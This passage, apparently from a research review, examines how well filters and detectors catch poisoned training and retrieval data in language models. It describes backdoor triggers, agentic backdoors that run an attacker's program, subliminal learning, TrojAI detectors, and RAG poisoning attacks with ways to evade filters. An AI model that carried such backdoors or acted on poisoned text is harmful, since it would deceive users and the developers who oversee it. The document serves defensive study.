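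Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation in tokens for a much larger model. They assume 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens in total, and a 5-trillion-parameter model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker needs to plant 287 million tokens, which is 0.00029% of the training data. If it catches 99%, 29 million tokens are enough. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let through enough poison to compromise a model.

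One of their inputs seems too low. Souly and colleagues report that their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which brings the total to 420,000 and raises the attacker's requirement by almost half. This hardly affects the conclusion, since that total is still a minute share of 100 trillion tokens.

Extrapolating to such a large model is riskier. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters, so the hypothetical one is nearly 400 times larger. The number of documents required stayed roughly constant while model size increased about twentyfold, but nobody knows whether it would stay constant up to the size of the hypothetical model. If it instead grew in proportion to the training data beyond 13 billion parameters, the attacker would need about 96,000 surviving documents and, with a 99% filter, would have to plant 9.6 million. That is still less than 0.02%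 of the training data, but planting that many would take much more work than buying a few lapsed websites. A more complicated behaviour than the simple ones in the experiment might also require more documents.

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that they assume no false positives. A false positive rate of 1% would discard a trillion tokens of clean text from their hypothetical training set.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the filter misses documents at random, because real filters tend to miss particular kinds of document. Zhang and colleagues studied tarpits, programs that trap web crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and ran the resulting text through the kind of filtering that developers use to clean training data. 16.4% of the text survived, but 91.9% did when they added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. An attacker who needed 250 such documents to get through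 would have to plant about 1,500 without the full stops and about 270 with them.

They also tested code from a service that deliberately generates faulty material for AI crawlers. A public pipeline for cleaning code kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. As a poison detector, the pipeline would have a detection rate of 6.4% and a false positive rate of 5.0%, which is barely better than discarding files at random. The results are good evidence that a filter's misses can follow a pattern an attacker could exploit, but weak evidence about purpose-built detectors, because these pipelines look for badly formed text and code, not poison.

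Suppose the company's 99% is an average over 100 equally common types of poison, and the filter always catches 99 of them and never catches the remaining one. An attacker who discovers the gap needs 250 documents instead of 25,000, while one who doesn't could plant a million and get none through. Attackers therefore benefit from learning how a filter works, which is why Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filtering methods secret.

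### The unknown denominator

This arithmetic assumes we know that 250 of the documents are poisoned. A real company knows only the "All" column of the two-by-two table. It could review the flagged documents to find out how many are poisoned, but the two poisoned documents that the filter missed are among 247 million that nobody has examined.

Moore and Clayton met the same problem when they measured how quickly specialist firms took down phishing websites. Sites that a firm had a contract to remove lasted 13 hours on average if the firm knew about them and 112 hours if it didn't. From its own records, the firm could have calculated only the 13-hour figure. Moore and Clayton knew about the undiscovered sites because they also had a competitor's list.

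A company can estimate its detection rate by reading a random sample of the corpus, comparing two detectors, or planting its own poisoned data.

### Random sampling

Reading a random sample requires no assumptions about how the attacker works, but the sample has to be very large. If one document in a million is poisoned, the chance that n randomly chosen documents include no poison is about (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n reaches about 3 million, so the company would need to read that many documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. At a minute each, this would take 50,000 hours.

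Ordinary surveys use much smaller samples because they measure common things. Zhang and colleagues needed 384 posts to estimate the share of toxic posts in general AI forums to within five percentage points. A sample of 384 documents from the hypothetical corpus would have about a 1 in 2,600 chance of including any poisoned documents.

The 3 million figure also holds only if readers recognise every poisoned document on sight. The sample has to double if they recognise only half of them, and no sample is large enough if the poisoned documents look like ordinary web pages.

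Finding one poisoned document would prove that the corpus contains poison, but the company can't calculate the filter's detection rate without also knowing how many poisoned documents the filter missed. If it missed three, the company would have to read about 156 million unflagged documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

If the company reads a sample of 3 million documents and finds none poisoned, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a million documents in the corpus are poisoned. In a corpus of this size, that still allows for nearly 250 poisoned documents, which may be enough to create a backdoor.

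Sampling becomes practical when the dataset is small. If 250 of the 10,000 examples in a fine-tuning set are poisoned, a random sample of about 120 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

### Two independent detectors

Ecologists developed capture-recapture to count wild animals. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and later make a second catch. If a large share of the second catch is already tagged, the first catch must have included a large share of the population.

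To apply this to poison, the company runs two detectors, A and B, and confirms every catch by hand. Suppose that A finds 150 poisoned documents, B finds 100, and 60 appear on both lists. The standard formula, which *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg* calls the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, gives:

total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 150 × 100 / 60 = 250

B's 100 documents act as a sample of all the poison. A caught 60 of them, so its detection rate should be about 60%. Epidemiologists measure disease reporting the same way. *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* divided the number of reported infections by a capture-recapture estimate of the true number to estimate the share of cases the system detected.

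*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out the method's four assumptions. The population must not change between the two catches, every member must be equally likely to be caught, the catches must be independent, and nobody may misidentify anything. A company can satisfy the first by freezing its corpus, but the others are harder to satisfy.

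Misidentification can ruin the estimate. Suppose the company skips the hand-checking and uses the raw flags of two independent filters, each with a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. Each filter flags about 2.5 million documents, and about 25,000 documents appear on both lists, nearly all of them clean. The formula then gives about 248 million poisoned documents, which is almost the entire corpus.

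Even with perfect checking, the estimated detection rate can be too high if some poison is harder to catch than the rest. Suppose that half of the 250 documents are crude and half are well disguised, and that each detector catches 80% of the crude ones and none of the disguised ones. Each finds 100, with 80 on both lists, so the formula gives a total of 125 and a detection rate of 80%. The true rate is 40%, because the formula leaves out the 125 disguised documents, which are on neither list.

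*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* states that when a case in one source is more likely to be in the other as well, the estimated total comes out too low. It recommends at least three sources because, with only two, there is no way to tell whether they depend on each other. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors for software inspection, where several people look for faults in the same document. Extra detectors would help the company notice that A and B tend to catch the same documents, but they would not help with poison that every detector misses, which is what a competent attacker will try to produce.

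*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes a way to guarantee independence by making the second catch a random sample of the whole population. If one document in a million were poisoned, the company would again have to read millions of documents.

Capture-recapture therefore seems most useful as a warning. If two quite different detectors each find confirmed poison and their lists barely overlap, both are probably missing a lot. If the lists overlap almost completely, the detectors may be catching nearly all the poison, or they may be missing the same kinds.

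### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the company knows the denominator because it planted the poison itself. Banerjee and Aarne call this canary testing and recommend it for the narrower purpose of finding out whether someone has sabotaged the filter. If the filter stops catching known poison that it used to catch, something has gone wrong. The planted documents don't need to resemble a real attack for this purpose.

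To estimate a detection rate, the company needs planted documents that resemble a real attacker's, and more of them than one might expect. If the filter catches 990 of 1,000 planted documents, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. Across that range, the number of documents an attacker would have to plant to get the same number past the filter more than triples, from about 14,000 to about 46,000. A claim of at least 99.9% would require the filter to catch about 3,000 planted documents without missing one. The testers should work on a copy of the corpus, because any planted document they forgot to remove from the original would poison it.

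Even a large test will overstate the detection rate if the planted documents are easier to catch than an attacker's. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a detector for malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. One configuration caught 99.88% of the malicious records labelled synthetic but only 86.2% of the original ones. The overall rate of 94.77% depended on the mixture of the two.

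The same gap would be a serious problem if the detector were used to filter training data, which it was not built to do. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get past the filter would have to plant about 208,000 at a detection rate of 99.88%, and about 1,800 at 86.2%.

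## What detection tests have found

A measured detection rate applies only to the kind and amount of poison the testers planted. A detector that works on a heavily poisoned dataset may fail on a lightly poisoned one, so it helps to know how much poison a real attack would need.

### How much poison a backdoor needs

The best evidence on this comes from the experiment behind the figure of 250 documents. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and ran every combination three times.

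The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and the hidden behaviour was writing gibberish. To test for it, the researchers gave each model 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model's predictions, so gibberish scores very high. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while the attack never succeeded with 100 documents.

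Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The researchers tried only three amounts, so 250 is not an exact threshold, and the minimum for this backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250.

The pattern also held for other behaviours. In one experiment, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples as with 1,000.

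There are several reasons not to treat 250 documents as a general threshold. The study tested only simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and it did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a product. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the research, adds that attackers may be limited less by the number of documents than by whether they can get anything into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

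### Follow-up work on other kinds of damage

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous backdoor could survive later training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

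In the largest model, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's computer, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. A prompt counted as a success if the agent produced the malicious command in any of 32 attempts, so these figures overstate how often a single attempt would succeed. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% after pre-training and the clean ones 58.3%, so a company that checked only general ability would not have noticed the poisoning.

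With the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, which supports the view that larger models are not safer. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so these results don't show whether the required number of documents stays constant as datasets grow.

The results from Hu and colleagues also suggest that harder behaviours need much more poison. In their experiments, a 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. When they reduced this to 2,500, still ten times the 250 used in the earlier work, the rare-string backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents scored even lower, at 0.8%, so neither number is precise. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need a near-perfect detection rate. A filter would have to catch 99.5% of 500,000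 poisoned documents to leave only 2,500, and even that might not remove the backdoor completely.

Poison that damages a model's general quality follows a different pattern, in which the poisoned share matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching models on clean and partly corrupted text, then compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ approximately followed a power law:

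Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results that changed with model size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective depended smoothly on ε, a would normally be 2, so doubling the poison would quadruple the damage. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers, and they suggest this is because rare examples carry much of the useful information in language, which breaks the smoothness assumption.

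The exponent a affects how much a filter reduces the damage. A filter that catches 99% of the poison cuts the poison's share of the data by a factor of about 100. If a is 1, the damage also falls by a factor of 100, but if a is 0.5, it falls only by a factor of 10. A backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents that survive the filter rather than their share. This comparison is tentative because Halder and colleagues deliberately used larger shares of poison than backdoor researchers usually do.

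### Detectors that examine the data

A data-level detector looks for suspicious items in a dataset. Early methods for text relied on simple statistics. ONION, from 2021, removes each word from a sentence in turn and measures how much the perplexity falls. A large fall suggests that the word was out of place, as rare trigger words often are.

ONION looks for out-of-place words by measuring how much a text's perplexity falls when each word is removed, so it needs a threshold for how large a fall is suspicious. *Cordyceps* (2026), a study of poisoning attacks on language models, ran an adapted version of ONION on 500 clean samples and chose thresholds that flagged 5% or 10% of them. Either rate may be tolerable for a small dataset but is far too high for a web-scale corpus. A detector that looks for out-of-place words is also unlikely to catch a trigger that is an ordinary phrase.

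More recent results on fine-tuning data are poor. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested four filters on poisoned examples designed to make a model reveal private training data. Three were anomaly detectors, which look for unusual text instead of a known attack, and the researchers applied each to the instructions, the responses and both together. The fourth was a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most of these configurations caught none of the poisoned examples.

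The best configuration had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Since precision cannot exceed 100%, an F1 score of 0.378 implies a detection rate of at least 23%. The paper reports that this filter missed most of the poison, so the rate was below 50%. F1 does not measure the false positive rate, because it ignores clean examples that a filter correctly keeps.

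The filters failed because the poisoned examples resembled ordinary, relevant question-and-answer pairs and contained nothing harmful. A detector trained on examples of this attack would probably do better, but its score would measure only how well it recognises a known attack. The code-cleaning pipeline discussed earlier had a similar problem.

### Poison with nothing suspicious in it

Some training data can change a model's behaviour in ways that have no visible connection to the data's content. In subliminal learning, a student model trained on data written by a teacher model acquires one of the teacher's traits, even though the data contains no reference to that trait.

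In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B, a freely available model, to respond only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only correctly formatted lists of whole numbers, so no German words remained. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists and 100,000 lists it had written for other users without the German instruction. The fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

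A filter that searched these lists of numbers for German text, or for anything else objectionable, would have a detection rate of zero. The numbers presumably contain some statistical trace of the teacher, since the student learns from it, but a content filter doesn't check for that. However, subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model, so an attacker would need to know or guess which one the victim uses.

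When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, without the clean ones, it never answered in German. Longer training didn't change this, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists raised the rate to at most 4%. They think this is because the name Michael and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so nothing in those lists ties German to the name rather than the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the German trait, and this contrast lets the model connect the two.

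Other kinds of poison behave in the same way. Clarke and colleagues trained an image classifier on 500 pictures of handwritten digits that had a white patch and the wrong label "7". The classifier then misread 9.8% of patched test digits from other classes as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training set raised this to 60.5%.

This is a serious problem for companies that test data one batch at a time. A company could fine-tune a test model on a new supplier's batch and find nothing wrong, but the same batch could still create a backdoor when mixed with clean data. A higher concentration of poison in the test data may not make the backdoor easier to detect. In training sets of 30,000 number lists, the German backdoor was strongest when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were.

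The effect has exceptions. Gemma-3-4b-it, another model in the experiments, learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists alone, with a rate of 74% in one run. Testing a new batch both alone and in a realistic mixture would therefore be reasonable.

### Detectors that examine the model

A model-level detector examines the finished model, which is often all a buyer can access. Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams built detectors and the organisers ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models.

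The two best methods in the competition were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when clean and poisoned examples are available for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computing power, and Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful method.

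In the main results of a 2024 round on language models, the four leading detectors each had a perfect area under the ROC curve of 1.0. The organisers had included a poisoned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When they ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely and were close to random guessing in the worst case.

Twelve models is a small sample, and the effect was smaller in an earlier round on question answering, where weaker backdoors reduced the area under the curve by less than 0.05 for the median detector. Even so, the 2024 results are worrying because an attacker may not need a reliable trigger. If thousands of people use a model, a trigger that works a third of the time could do plenty of damage, and planting it may also require less poisoned data.

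The TrojAI detectors also had advantages that a buyer might lack. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) focuses on rounds that supplied at least 40 training models for each model design, so teams could adjust their detectors using labelled examples of the kind of backdoor they would face. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to a particular round, and that many were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the number of training passes. A method that worked on images often needed substantial changes to work on text.

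False positives were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can have accidental backdoors. A classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural trojans". Flagging one is a false positive if the test is for deliberate poisoning, but the flaw is still a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Testers need to decide in advance whether they are looking for deliberate poisoning or for any exploitable backdoor.

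The programme also tested whether linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals while it processes text, could recognise when a backdoor had become active. Across the backdoors in 40 models, the median area under the curve was 0.993. The result is useful for understanding backdoors, but the researchers trained each probe on inputs containing the trigger, which a defender would not normally know.

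In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) tested a detection method that does not require knowing what the attacker planted. Their attack makes a model insert chosen content, such as the name of a country, whenever it performs one type of task, such as writing verse, without needing a trigger word. They created 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones for each.

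The method first compares the fine-tuned model with the original on 141 tasks and selects the three on which their predictions differ most. It then collects answers from both models on those tasks. If a new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's, the method reports poisoning.

The detector identified the correct task for 56 of the 108 poisoned models (52%). Among the 53 models in which the attack succeeded, it did so for 45 (85%). The higher rate is less impressive than it looks because Sun and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers, which is also the detector's threshold for reporting poisoning. An attack that affected 40% of answers would count as a failure, even though it might be enough for the attacker.

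The method flagged 1 of 30 clean models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.1% to 17%. The false alarm came from the harmless phrase "make sure", which the model had started to repeat after ordinary fine-tuning.

Sun and colleagues also show that a detection rate can rise at the expense of more false alarms. They tested the second step separately, giving it the task the attacker had targeted. It detected 64 of the 108 poisoned models. Without the comparison with the original model, it detected 107, but it also raised at least one false alarm on 28 of the 30 clean models.

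The table compares the main tests. The TrojAI rates are for the best possible threshold, which a buyer would not know in advance. A dash means the comparison has no figure.

| Test | What it examined | Detection rate | False positive rate | Share of data poisoned | Had the detector seen this type of attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* | Fine-tuning examples | 0% in most configurations, 23–50% in the best | — | — | No, the anomaly detectors looked for unusual text |
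| Reese and colleagues, leading language-model detectors, official test | Models | 100% | 0% | 1% or 2% | Yes, from labelled training models |
| Reese and colleagues, same detectors, weaker backdoors | Models | Varied, close to guessing in the worst case | Varied | 1% or 2% | Yes, but with more reliable triggers |
| Sun and colleagues | Models | 52% overall, 85% for successful attacks | 3% | 1.0–4.8% | No, but the targeted task was on its list |

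These percentages can't be ranked against each other because the first row is a percentage of training examples, the other rows are percentages of models, and each test used a different attack.

### What carries over to a live pipeline

The most transferable findings are about how detection fails, because they don't depend on the exact numbers in a particular experiment. A filter for bad content can miss well-written poisoned text, and results on strong backdoors may not apply to weak ones.

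The detection rates are much less transferable, partly because the share of poisoned data varies so much. The lowest share in the model-level tests was 1%. In the pre-training experiment, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, a share about 6,000 times smaller. A data-level filter has to find those documents among far more clean ones. For a model-level detector, the share may matter less than how strongly the model shows the planted behaviour. Sun and colleagues' smallest attacks used only ten poisoned examples, and the method still detected some of those attacks.

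Base rates also matter when screening whole models. Suppose a company screens 1,000 fine-tuned models from a public hub, one of which contains a successful attack. With the rates from Sun and colleagues, it would flag about 33 clean models and have an 85% chance of flagging the poisoned one. Investigating 34 models is feasible, unlike reviewing millions of documents, so a model-level audit can be useful at a false positive rate that would be too high for filtering a web crawl.

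A live pipeline may also violate a detection method's assumptions. Sun and colleagues' method compares a fine-tuned model with its original, so it needs a clean original. If someone had poisoned the original during pre-training, both models might produce the planted content, and the comparison would miss it. The method failed in a similar way in their tests when an attack planted the word "Birds" in verse. The word appeared in 92% of the poisoned model's answers, but the method missed it because the original model also used the word.

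The method also assumes that the list of tasks includes the targeted one. When Sun and colleagues removed the targeted task, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Adding more tasks to the second step is not an easy solution, because using all 141 flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Varied training data also weakened detection. In a smaller test of 12 poisoned models, the method correctly reported 8 when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but at most 2 when it covered 40 or 100. Checking the ten most suspicious tasks instead of three brought the number back to 8, but generating the answers took 3.3 times as much computation.

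The TrojAI programme also did not cover models above about 7 billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or agents. Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about extending traditional methods to today's largest language models, which accept too many possible inputs to search.

Finally, poison designed to evade a particular detector can sharply lower that detector's measured detection rate, and most of these attacks were not designed that way.

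### Layered defences

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poisoned samples first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This is a good reason to keep copies of training data and rescan them as detectors improve, but it is less reassuring about the period before anyone finds a backdoor.

Since no single check is reliable, defenders usually recommend several. Banerjee and Aarne propose four layers: securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the model, and monitoring the system's behaviour in use. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped. Hu and colleagues think monitoring is especially practical for agents. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to run a harmful command, and software can block it or ask a person to approve it.

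Combining several layers of defense can give strong protection. If a data filter stopped 60% of attacks, a model audit caught 85% of those that remained, and a command monitor blocked 80% of the rest, only 1.2% would succeed. This calculation assumes that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely to get past the next, which is optimistic if a skilled attacker prepares for all three. False alarms also accumulate, because each layer flags some clean items.

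TrojAI's results offer some support for combining different detection methods. Combinations of detectors from several teams outperformed combinations from a single team, probably because different teams' detectors made different mistakes. But combining detectors did not consistently improve results on models held back from the main test.

Even after a company detects a backdoor, removing it completely without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. The company may therefore have to discard the model and train another, which makes a late discovery expensive.

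### Guarantees up to a stated number

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that a limited number of poisoned items cannot change a system's answer, so no one has to find those items.

One such method divides the training examples into separate groups, trains a model on each group and has the models vote. A rule based only on an example's content, such as its hash, determines its group, so adding one example never moves another. Each poisoned example can then affect only one model. Suppose the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. In the worst case, r poisoned examples move r votes from the winner to the runner-up, so the answer is safe as long as:

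n₁ − r > n₂ + r

If 1,001 models vote 800 to 201 for an answer, up to 299 poisoned examples are guaranteed not to change it. The proof covers any kind of poison, including kinds not yet known, and doesn't depend on a detection rate.

Voting requires at least 501 models to guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, even if all the models agree. In a corpus of 250 million documents, each model would learn from about 500,000 of them, or 0.2% of the data, and would be much weaker. The company would also have to run all 501 models for every answer. Voting suits tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as deciding whether an email is spam, but it is awkward for free text because two models rarely write the same sentence.

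The method is more practical for small datasets. A company could split 10,000 fine-tuning examples into 50 groups of about 200 and train a model on each. If the models' vote was unanimous, 24 poisoned examples would not be enough to change the result. This protects only against poisoned fine-tuning data. If all 50 models start from the same poisoned base model, they could all give the same wrong answer.

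The guarantee also applies to each answer separately, so a system might be protected on an easy question but not on a close one. A suitable indicator would be the share of test answers that are both correct and guaranteed against a stated number of poisoned items.

To choose how many poisoned documents the guarantee should cover, the company still has to estimate how many an attacker could plant, so the problem of the unknown denominator remains. The upper estimate for poison planted through well-timed Wikipedia edits was 0.27% of one public dataset, which would be 675,000 documents in a corpus of 250 million. A guarantee against that many would require more than 1.35 million models, each trained on fewer than 200 documents.

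## Indicators for data that a system retrieves

A company can scan a training set once before training a model, but a retrieval store keeps changing, often daily. A poisoned page can affect answers as soon as the system can fetch it, without any retraining, but it does no harm if no question ever brings it up. The share of poisoned items in the store is therefore a poor measure of the risk, and tracking passages from the store to the answer is more useful.

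### What to count at each step

Retrieval-augmented generation first splits each source document into passages. One poisoned web page can become twenty poisoned passages, so an indicator's definition has to make clear whether it counts documents or passages.

The software then indexes the passages. At this stage, the operator can count additions, changes and deletions since the last update, and measure how long a change at the source takes to reach the index. If deletions take a week to reach it, the system can still retrieve a poisoned passage for a week after someone removes the original.

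When a user asks a question, the system searches the index for relevant passages. An operator who logs the results can calculate how often the system retrieves each passage. An investigator would need the same log to find out which users received a poisoned answer.

The system then inserts the passages into the model's prompt, sometimes after a filter removes a few. In a seeded test, the operator can count how many planted passages get past the filter and how many clean ones it discards.

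Finally, the model writes its answer. Testers can count how often the answer is the one the attacker wanted, and separately how often it cites a poisoned source.

### Five passages in a million

Contamination by store is the share of passages in the store that are poisoned. Contamination by query is the share of passages returned for a question that are poisoned. Suppose a store holds a million passages, and five of them are poisoned and concern the same question. Contamination by store is 0.0005%. If the system returns five passages for that question and the attacker wrote all of them, contamination by query is 100%.

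An average over many questions can hide an attack that targets only one. If the operator tests 10,000 questions and the attacker has targeted one, average contamination by query is 0.01%. The operator should state which questions it asked and report the worst results as well as the average. Questions from real traffic show how many users an attack reaches, but they may miss a rare question that an attacker cares about, such as the safe dose of an unusual drug.

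The model may not repeat the false claim even when every returned passage is poisoned. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions that get the attacker's chosen answer. The number of wrong answers also depends on the time from planting to removal. If 200 people a day ask the targeted question and the attack succeeds 60% of the time, 30 days of exposure produce 3,600 wrong answers. Removing the passages after three days would cut this to 360.

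### PoisonedRAG and its successors

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that an attack on this scale can work. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers, picked a false answer to each, and added five malicious passages per question to a store of 2,681,468 clean ones. The model answered 70% of the questions correctly without the attack and gave the false answer to 97% with it.

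Each malicious passage began with the target question, copied word for word so that the search would rank the passage highly. The rest was a text of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that supported the false answer. The attacker did not need access to the store's contents, the search software or the model.

The malicious passages made up 96% of the results retrieved for the targeted questions. Zou and colleagues call this figure "Precision", but it measures how much of the results the attacker filled and is unrelated to a filter's precision.

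Their comparisons show why contamination by query and attack success need separate indicators. Planted passages that contained only the question filled every place in the retrieved results but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. Passages that contained only the supporting text filled 48% of the places and produced the false answer 69% of the time.

Later tests produced lower success rates. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and 7 defences. PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time on the same collection of questions and passages. The rate was probably lower in part because Zhang and colleagues used a different language model.

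When a moderate number of passages with correct answers was added to the store, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and its share of the retrieved passages fell from 96% to 48%. With a large number added, the figures fell to 3% and 19%. These drops occurred without a filter, so a low attack success rate may only show that the store covers the tested topics well. The same system could be much more vulnerable on a topic with only one correct passage.

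*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when poisoned passages outnumber correct ones among the retrieved results. It proposes an attack called CorruptRAG, which can, for example, present the false answer as a correction that the latest data confirms. In the moderately enlarged store, one version of CorruptRAG made up 40% of the retrieved results and succeeded 50% of the time, while PoisonedRAG made up 48% and succeeded 11% of the time. An operator who tracked only contamination by query would have wrongly ranked PoisonedRAG as the greater threat.

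The defences also varied widely in effectiveness. On the original store, a filter that looks for improbable text reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62% to 60%. TrustRAG, which combines a filter with changes to how the model uses the passages, reduced it to 5%.

### Do the filters recognise poison?

TrustRAG's apparently excellent result comes from a benchmark in which the poisoned passages contained the target question word for word. A filter could catch these passages by detecting the copied question, but an attacker can leave the question out.

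In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) looked for such giveaways in 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used poison that contained the target question. In five others, the poison had a telltale length or repeated itself. In one of these five, every clean passage had 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so word count alone separated them almost perfectly.

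Kumar and Sahaym tested how much the copied question matters by deleting it from PoisonedRAG's passages and changing nothing else. The search still returned 93% of the passages for their targets. RAGuard, a published filter they rebuilt for the test, caught 81% of the passages with the question but only 24% without it.

TrustRAG's first filtering stage had a similar weakness. It caught all the poisoned passages in a medical collection, but missed 83% of them once the researchers padded them with shuffled words to match the length of clean passages. This doesn't show how the complete TrustRAG system would perform, but it is a good reason not to treat the 5% success rate as typical.

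Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report a false positive rate at the threshold the defence uses. In tests on four collections, RAGuard wrongly removed about 10% of clean passages. If its errors are independent, about 40% of harmless questions would lose at least one of their five retrieved passages. The system can still answer correctly if many passages cover the topic, but if few do, the removed passage may be the only correct one.

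The same study shows how the area under the curve can mislead. An experimental detector that Kumar and Sahaym built had an area of 0.953 on the padded medical poison, yet missed 98.6% of it at the threshold they had set. Resetting the threshold to allow a 5% false positive rate reduced the misses to 32.1%. The operator of a live system would not know to reset it without a seeded test that used the new kind of poison.

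They propose checking how often the poisoned passages contain the target question, and how much their lengths differ from those of clean passages, before trusting a test based on the poisoned set. This is a sensible way to spot a benchmark that may be easy, but it predicts individual results badly. It predicted the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence.

### Research agents and manipulated datasets

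The operator of an AI agent that searches the open internet has no fixed data store to scan. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested what happens when such agents come across manipulated research data.

The researchers took real datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and made altered copies with misleading descriptions. Some copies contradicted the original finding and others exaggerated it. To avoid spreading false data, they kept the copies in private repositories on four data-sharing platforms and made them look public to the agents. In 450 runs in total, they asked three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) to research the topics, without mentioning any dataset.

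The agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84% of runs. In 50% of runs, the false finding appeared in the agent's report without a caveat or any sign of suspicion, which Gyevnár and colleagues count as full success. In another 10%, it appeared with a caveat or partial detection. The agents flagged a problem in only 27 runs (6%), blaming an honest error in the data or methods in 23 of them and deliberate manipulation in four.

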